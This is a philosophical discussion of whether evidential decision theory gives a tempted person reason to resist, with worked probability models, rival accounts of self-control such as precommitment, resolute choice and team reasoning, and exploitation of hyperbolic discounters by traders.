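Suppose a person has some fixed probability of resisting on each occasion but begins with no idea what it is, and so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If they have resisted r times in n choices, the probability that they will resist on any later occasion is (r + 1)/(n + 2). Today's choice adds one to n, and also adds one to r if they resist. The two probabilities that make up the evidential shift are therefore:

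After resisting today: (r + 2)/(n + 3)

After yielding today: (r + 1)/(n + 3)

The difference is 1/(n + 3), however often the person has resisted in the past. With no record at all the shift is 1/3, and after ten choices it is 1/13. In the recurring-choice model, where resisting costs 5 and the temptation returns every ten days, the number of later occasions needed to justify resisting rises very quickly:

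| Earlier choices | Evidential shift | Later occasions needed | Time they would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 9 | 3 months |
| 3 | 1/6 | 79 | 2 years |
| 5 | 1/8 | About 330 | 9 years |
| 10 | 1/13 | About 11,800 | Over 320 years |

A daily temptation gives the person more time, but the record of past choices also builds up faster. After ten daily choices, 13 more days are enough to make resisting worthwhile, but after a year of daily choices it would take nearly two trillion more days.

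If people change, old choices count for less and today's counts for more, but today's choice is also weaker evidence about the distant future. Suppose there is a one in five chance between one occasion and the next that the person's tendency to resist is replaced by a new one, again with every value equally likely. The shift for the next occasion is then at most about 0.27 for someone with no record, and it falls by a fifth with each further occasion. At that rate of decline, the shift would have to start at about 0.48 for resisting to be the better choice in the model, so this person should yield.

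A better reply is that some people follow a rule without exception. Suppose a person starts out thinking it equally likely that they always resist or that they resist at some unknown rate, as before. They then resist ten times in a row. If they resist again today, the probability of resisting on a later occasion is over 99 per cent (168/169), compared with 85 per cent (11/13) if they yield. The difference is about 0.15, almost twice what it was without the possibility of a strict rule, and 137 later occasions, or less than four years' worth, are enough to justify resisting.

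This version of the model also reproduces the downward spiral that Ainslie describes. A person who yields after ten successes learns that they have no unbroken rule to keep, and the shift drops to 1/14 the next time, so they have less evidential reason to resist. Monterosso and colleagues, whom Ainslie cites, found something similar in prisoner's dilemma games. False reports that a partner had defected disrupted cooperation more, and for longer, than false reports that a partner had cooperated disrupted defection.

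The reply doesn't help someone who has resisted six times out of ten. They already know they don't follow a strict rule, and their shift is 1/13 unless they have some reason to think the old record no longer applies. A new resolution might be such a reason, or perhaps having just been persuaded by Ahmed's argument, but people who have often made resolutions will also have a record of how those turned out.

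### A known last occasion

The last test of the argument adapts a familiar problem about prisoner's dilemmas that two people repeat a known number of times. It concerns a worker who is certain of always following EDT and knows that Friday's coffee break will be the last before retirement. Resisting on Friday can't be evidence about later breaks, because there are none, so the worker will yield. The worker knows this on Thursday, so resisting then can't be evidence of resisting on Friday, and the worker will yield on Thursday too. The same reasoning applies to Wednesday and every earlier day back to the present. Someone with thousands of coffee breaks ahead should therefore yield at every one, even if they would much prefer to resist at all of them.

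The simplest reply is that people seldom know which occasion will be the last. Retirement ends coffee breaks at the office but not television. Ainslie's audience game stops at an unpredictable point, and Hofmeyr and colleagues told their participants to expect "from four to six" choices. If the chance of the series ending is the same each time, every occasion looks the same to someone with no record of past choices. That person could be certain of choosing the same way every time without yet knowing which way. Their evidential shift would then be 1, and they should resist if the series is likely to last long enough.

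Even when the worker knows which occasion is the last, the reasoning depends on their being certain what they will do on each later day. A worker who thinks they might resist on Friday out of habit or stubbornness can treat Thursday's choice as some evidence about Friday's, and today's choice as evidence about both. But the fewer breaks remain, the stronger that evidence must be for EDT to support resisting, so even this worker should expect EDT to stop supporting it at some point near the end.

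## Rival accounts of self-control and the test of consistency over time

Ahmed's argument gives a tempted person a reason to resist only if the present choice is evidence about later ones. Other philosophers find the reason in foresight, in an earlier plan, in the interests of the whole person, or in values that survive the temptation. Some of these reasons also apply to a temptation that comes only once.

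### Precommitment

A sophisticated chooser predicts their later choices and takes them into account now. In the television example, you know at the start of the coffee break that one episode will make you want a second. Your real options are therefore no episodes or two, and you prefer none. So you watch nothing, although at every point in the afternoon you would rather watch one episode than none. In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma (2017) treats skipping the first episode as a form of precommitment that involves a sacrifice.

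There are often ways to precommit that sacrifice less. Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, suggests that someone who wants only one biscuit at teatime could give away the rest of the packet, or bet a colleague that they will stop at one. In the example of choosing between 30 units and 100 units three days later, a person ten days away from the smaller reward values the larger one 4.42 more, so they should be willing to give up to that amount to remove the temptation.

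Martin Peterson and Peter Vallentyne, whose chapter Pettigrew also summarises, point out that people sometimes resist temptation, so they shouldn't be certain they will give in. They propose that a sophisticated chooser should assign a probability to each later choice. If one episode is worth 10 to you, none is worth 6 and two are worth nothing, you should watch the first if you are more than 60 per cent likely to stop after it.

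An evidential reasoner can plan ahead in this way too, but sophisticated choice provides no reason to resist once the temptation has arrived, which is when Ahmed's argument applies. Precommitment, however, can make his argument unnecessary. Suppose the person in the worked model, who faces five later occasions, could buy a device that guaranteed resistance on all five. Yielding today and resisting later is worth 48.4, while resisting today without the device has an expected value of 41.0. So if the device costs less than 7.4, they should buy it and yield today. Once they have the device, today's choice is no longer evidence about whether they will resist later. Ahmed's argument is therefore most useful for temptations that people can't cheaply remove in advance.

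### Keeping to a plan

Edward McClennen's resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if they would later prefer to do something else. As Thoma explains, McClennen defends this when the person, at every stage, ranks the plan at least as high as sophisticated choice. The television example meets this condition, because resolving to watch one episode and then stopping gives you an outcome that you always prefer to watching none.

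Keeping to a plan to resist temptation does not always pass the test. A sophisticated chooser who faces the choice between 30 and 100 units and has no way to avoid the temptation will take the 30 when the time comes, because they then prefer it to waiting. Keeping to the plan would therefore be worse by their preferences at that time. The plan passes only if the person would otherwise have given up something to precommit, because resolve then secures the same reward without that loss. Peterson and Vallentyne add that resolute choice is open only to people with perfect self-control, which few people have.

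David Gauthier proposes that people should judge their way of deliberating as a whole, instead of each act separately, by how well it serves their preferences. Thoma calls this a two-tier account, and objects that during temptation the preferences used to judge ways of deliberating have also shifted. Someone who now wants a second episode will favor a way of deliberating that allows it. In later work Gauthier appeals to "vanishing point" preferences, which concern similar choices further off. Even while tempted, you may prefer to stop after one episode tomorrow. Thoma accepts that you would then prefer always resisting to always yielding, but replies that you would like a policy with "just this one exception" even better.

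Ahmed has an answer to Thoma's objection. Making an exception today and resisting later is the best outcome in the worked model too, but an evidential reasoner can't count on getting it, because yielding today is evidence of yielding later. Gauthier starts from nearly the same preferences as Ahmed, but he needs a rule that people should treat similar cases alike, while Ahmed needs only the expectation that they will.

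Richard Holton defends plans in another way. He argues that it can be rational not to reconsider a resolution, though he accepts that someone who does reconsider may rationally change their mind. Gold replies that just remembering a resolution against a second biscuit makes it easy to infer that you now want one. Ahmed's reason for resisting can survive reconsideration because it comes from what the person wants while tempted.

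### A team of successive selves

Gold's own solution is for the tempted self to ask "What should I-over-time do?" and then ask how it can play its part. She borrows this from the theory of team reasoning, in which members of a group work out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then each do their share. Two players who reason this way in a prisoner's dilemma will cooperate. Enough of a person's selves may also need to contribute before any of them benefits, as when someone has to study on enough evenings to pass an exam.

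Team reasoning doesn't require today's choice to be evidence of later ones, but it works only for a tempted self that identifies with the person over time.

Thoma doubts that cooperation between selves can make resisting temptation a requirement of instrumental rationality. She adapts David Hume's example of two farmers who would both gain by helping each other harvest. If a person's selves are separate agents, the tempted self never agreed to the earlier resolution. That self is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field unasked, hoping for help in return. Unless the farmer cares about being nice or about social norms, he has no instrumental reason to return the favour. If the selves are a single agent, that agent has changed its mind, and a farmer who promised to help has no reason to insist on helping once his neighbour would rather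 work alone.

Pettigrew suggests a position in between, modelled on an activist group whose members take turns leading. The current leader can favour their own preferences but must give some weight to everyone else's. This would often favour resisting temptation, but it assumes that a tempted self has the duties of a leader, which the separate agents in Thoma's account would deny. Ahmed avoids this difficulty because, on his account, today's self owes nothing to earlier selves and resists because it already wants later selves to resist.

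### What the tempted person values

According to Pettigrew, Thoma and Alfred Mele distinguish evaluative preferences, a person's judgements of what is best all things considered, from motivational preferences, which do most to determine what the person does. Under temptation, the motivational preferences shift but the evaluative ones stay fixed, so the person should resist, even if they probably won't.

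Thoma suggests that because the shift is so brief, the person may never have stopped wanting to finish their work and may just be confused for a moment about what they want. She doesn't think this is true in every case. A woman who asks for an epidural in labour, after a well-informed decision not to have one, may have a better grasp of what she cares about than she did before.

The disagreement with Ahmed concerns the 5 units that the person gains by yielding in the worked model. Ahmed treats this figure as an accurate measure of what the person wants and looks for something to outweigh it. But if the person's underlying desires favour waiting, the figure is inaccurate, and they should resist even without evidence about their later choices. They may still find resisting hard, and the evidential argument could then help motivate them, because it appeals to preferences that still move them.

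Chrisoula Andreou defends giving in to temptation in her chapter of Bermúdez's collection. According to Pettigrew, she argues that a good motivational system gives competing desires their turns but also takes advantage of unusually good opportunities to satisfy one of them. Even when it is working properly, such a system may well lead a person to give in.

Andreou also contributed an essay to Ahmed's collection *Newcomb's Problem*, in which, according to Jack Spencer's review, she considers whether it can ever be rational to choose an option one knows to be the worst available. One of her cases is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers someone a fortune for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. The money arrives before the time to drink, so by then drinking can only make the person ill. Someone who has resolved to resist a single temptation faces a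 similar question if their preferences have really shifted, because resisting is then worse by their present preferences.

### One temptation or many

Suppose someone faces a choice between 30 units now and 100 in three days only once in their life, and their choice is no evidence of how they will handle other temptations. Under both EDT and CDT, they should take the 30 units when the day comes.

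A team reasoner can still resist. If the person over time counts each reward at its full size, waiting is better by 100 to 30, whether or not the choice will recur. The same is true if the person's evaluative preferences still favour waiting. Resolute choice depends more on whether the temptation recurs. In an open-ended series, someone who prefers resisting every time to yielding every time can satisfy McClennen's condition even without a way to precommit.

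| Account | A temptation that recurs | A temptation that never recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed's argument | Resist if today's choice is strong enough evidence about later ones | Yield |
| Sophisticated choice | Remove later temptations in advance if the price is low enough | Remove it in advance if possible, but yield if it arrives |
| Resolute choice | Keep to the plan if it is better at every stage than yielding every time | Keep to the plan if the alternative was costly precommitment |
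| Team reasoning | Resist if one identifies with the person over time | The same |
| Fixed evaluative preferences | Resist if one still judges it best | The same |

People who think it irrational to give in even once will therefore find more support in Thoma, Mele or Gold than in Ahmed. But they have to show that the person's earlier judgement is still their real judgement, or that the tempted self ought to take the longer view. Ahmed assumes neither, though his argument does depend on evidential decision theory.

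### Whether EDT makes a person consistent

In the worked model, someone who resists on every occasion keeps to their plan, so they are dynamically consistent even though their ranking of the two rewards reverses each time. If they faced the same two rewards on one of those days in a choice with no bearing on the series, the rational choice under EDT would be the smaller one.

For the plan to hold, the evidential shift multiplied by the value of later resistance has to exceed 5 on every occasion. Suppose there are six occasions and the shift stays at 0.45. On the first, with five still to come, the shift has to exceed 0.42, so the person resists. On the second, later resistance is worth only 10.7, so the shift has to exceed 0.47 and the person yields. They abandon the plan without having learned anything unexpected. If they had foreseen this, resisting on the first occasion would not have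 been evidence that they would resist on the second, which is the same difficulty that a known last occasion raises.

The plan is more secure in an open-ended series, where the future looks the same each time. But a long record of past choices may still reduce the shift until the person should yield. Strictly, they wouldn't be dynamically inconsistent, because they would have learned something about themselves, but they would still have broken the plan.

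Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021) says that EDT "evaluates future options in the same way as present ones", but this guarantees less consistency than it might seem to. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem* (edited by Arif Ahmed), shows how CDT differs with an example in which you must drink from one of two vials. A predictor who is right 60 per cent of the time has put poison in the vial she expects you to choose. You can pay a trivial sum to let a coin decide, and she cannot predict the coin.

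A causal reasoner who has to decide beforehand whether to use the coin or leave the choice to their later self will pay for the coin, because their later self would have a 60 per cent chance of drinking poison. But on the version of CDT that James Joyce defends, a reasoner who chooses directly between left, right and the coin should deliberate until they are equally likely to choose either vial. Each vial then seems 50 per cent likely to be poisoned, so the coin isn't worth paying for. An evidential reasoner pays for the coin in both situations.

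When planning for a recurring temptation, a causal reasoner may treat the first choice as evidence about later ones, then ignore that evidence when the time comes to choose. An evidential reasoner counts it both times, so evidential decision theory avoids one source of inconsistency. But the theory doesn't stop the value of the rewards from changing, so an evidential reasoner who faces a temptation only once will still plan to wait and then yield.

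### How a trader profits from a preference reversal

Suppose the hyperbolic discounter is due to receive the 30 units. Ten days ahead, a trader offers to replace them with the 100 units for an immediate fee of 1, and the person accepts because the exchange is worth 4.42 to them. On the day the 30 units are due, the trader offers to reverse the exchange for another fee of 1. The reversal is worth 5 to the person, so they accept again. They end up with the reward they started with, having paid 2 units in fees.

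A sophisticated chooser would foresee the second exchange and refuse the first, but *Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed 2018) describes a pair of trades that foresight does not prevent. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a Thursday unit at 0.8 of a Wednesday unit, but by Tuesday she values it at only 0.2.

| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
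| At the start | 60 | 60 |
| On Monday, she gives up 20 on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday | 40 | 90 |
| On Tuesday, she gives up 40 on Thursday for 10 on Wednesday | 50 | 50 |

Alice accepts the first trade because on Monday 30 Thursday units are worth 24 Wednesday units to her. She accepts the second because on Tuesday 40 Thursday units are worth only 8 Wednesday units to her. Together, the trades lose her 10 units on Wednesday and 10 on Thursday. If the units were transferable goods, such as bars of chocolate, the trader would gain 10 on each of those days.

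Foresight doesn't help, because she would accept Tuesday's offer whatever she did on Monday. If she refused on Monday, she would end up with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday. On Monday she values that outcome at 86 Wednesday units, and 50 units on each day at 90. So she should accept the first trade even though she knows what will follow, unless she can bind herself to refuse the second.

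Ahmed shows that this kind of exploitation is possible whenever a person is equally patient at all times but discounts delays of the same length differently depending on how soon they begin. He uses this result against Derek Parfit's argument that people can reasonably care less about their distant future because they will have fewer psychological connections to their distant selves. Ahmed replies that some connections fade faster than others. If half of a person's memories and a fifth of their character traits disappeared each day, and both counted equally, a one-day delay starting tomorrow would reduce a reward's value by about 32 per cent, and one starting the day after by about 28 per cent. Parfit's reason would therefore support discounting that leaves people open to exploitation, which Ahmed thinks is "plausibly irrational".

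A person could stay consistent over time by becoming more patient at just the right rate. Ahmed gives a formula under which waiting from day 8 to day 9 reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent, whether the person judges it today or a week from now. He objects that the length of a person's past shouldn't affect how much they care about their future. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, answers that the date itself needn't matter, since someone may feel more closely connected to tomorrow's self on the day their first child is born than on an ordinary day.

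The evidential argument could also protect Alice from a trader who came back every week. Accepting Tuesday's offer gains her only 2 units by her own reckoning at the time. If refusing it were good evidence that she would refuse in later weeks, and she already preferred those later refusals, EDT might recommend refusing. The argument would not protect her from a trader who came only once.

### Whether exploitable preferences are irrational

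Pettigrew denies that being exploitable makes a person irrational. In his example, someone could have a free ticket to one musical but pays in the morning to get a ticket to another instead, then pays again in the afternoon to switch back to the first. They would have saved money by preferring the first musical all day. But if the only choice had been in the morning, that preference would have left them with the ticket they actually liked less at the time. No other set of preferences is better for every choice they might face.

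Alice's case is harder to excuse, because on both Monday and Tuesday she prefers 60 units each day to 50. Still, Pettigrew's distinction between preferences and choices applies to her too. Her preferences lead to a bad result if she meets the right trader, which may never happen.

Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, questions the wider view that rational people must discount exponentially. He constructs what he considers the best case for this view, which is that discounting must be exponential if people should avoid preferences that others can exploit and shouldn't care about a date merely because of its position in time. He also cites Ahmed's paper as arguing that discounting for weaker personal identity is rational, which is the reverse of the paper's conclusion.

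Callender rejects the argument that people whose preferences change over time can be exploited, because a trader would have to know when they will change their mind and at what price, and most people seldom meet such a trader. He also denies that such changes are irrational in themselves. People often have good reasons to change, and it would be odd to buy a bright orange car only because one had wanted it ten years earlier. In a study in rural Nigeria that he cites, 43.4 per cent of participants changed their preferences over time, but only about half of those had also departed from the exponential pattern in choices made on a single date. Some of the others had unexpectedly lost income.

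Against the second principle, Callender argues that nobody can separate time from ageing, uncertainty and the prospect of death, all of which can justify discounting. Someone whose food or housing is insecure may do best by discounting steeply and hyperbolically. Exponential discounting does not guarantee prudence, since an exponential discounter can be impatient enough to spend a fortune in one weekend.

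These are good reasons not to treat every departure from exponential discounting as a mistake. But Callender allows that the exponential standard is right when little changes between the plan and the choice, as when someone sets an alarm for the next morning. Usually even less changes during one episode of a television programme, so his argument does little to defend someone who planned to stop after one episode and then watches a second.
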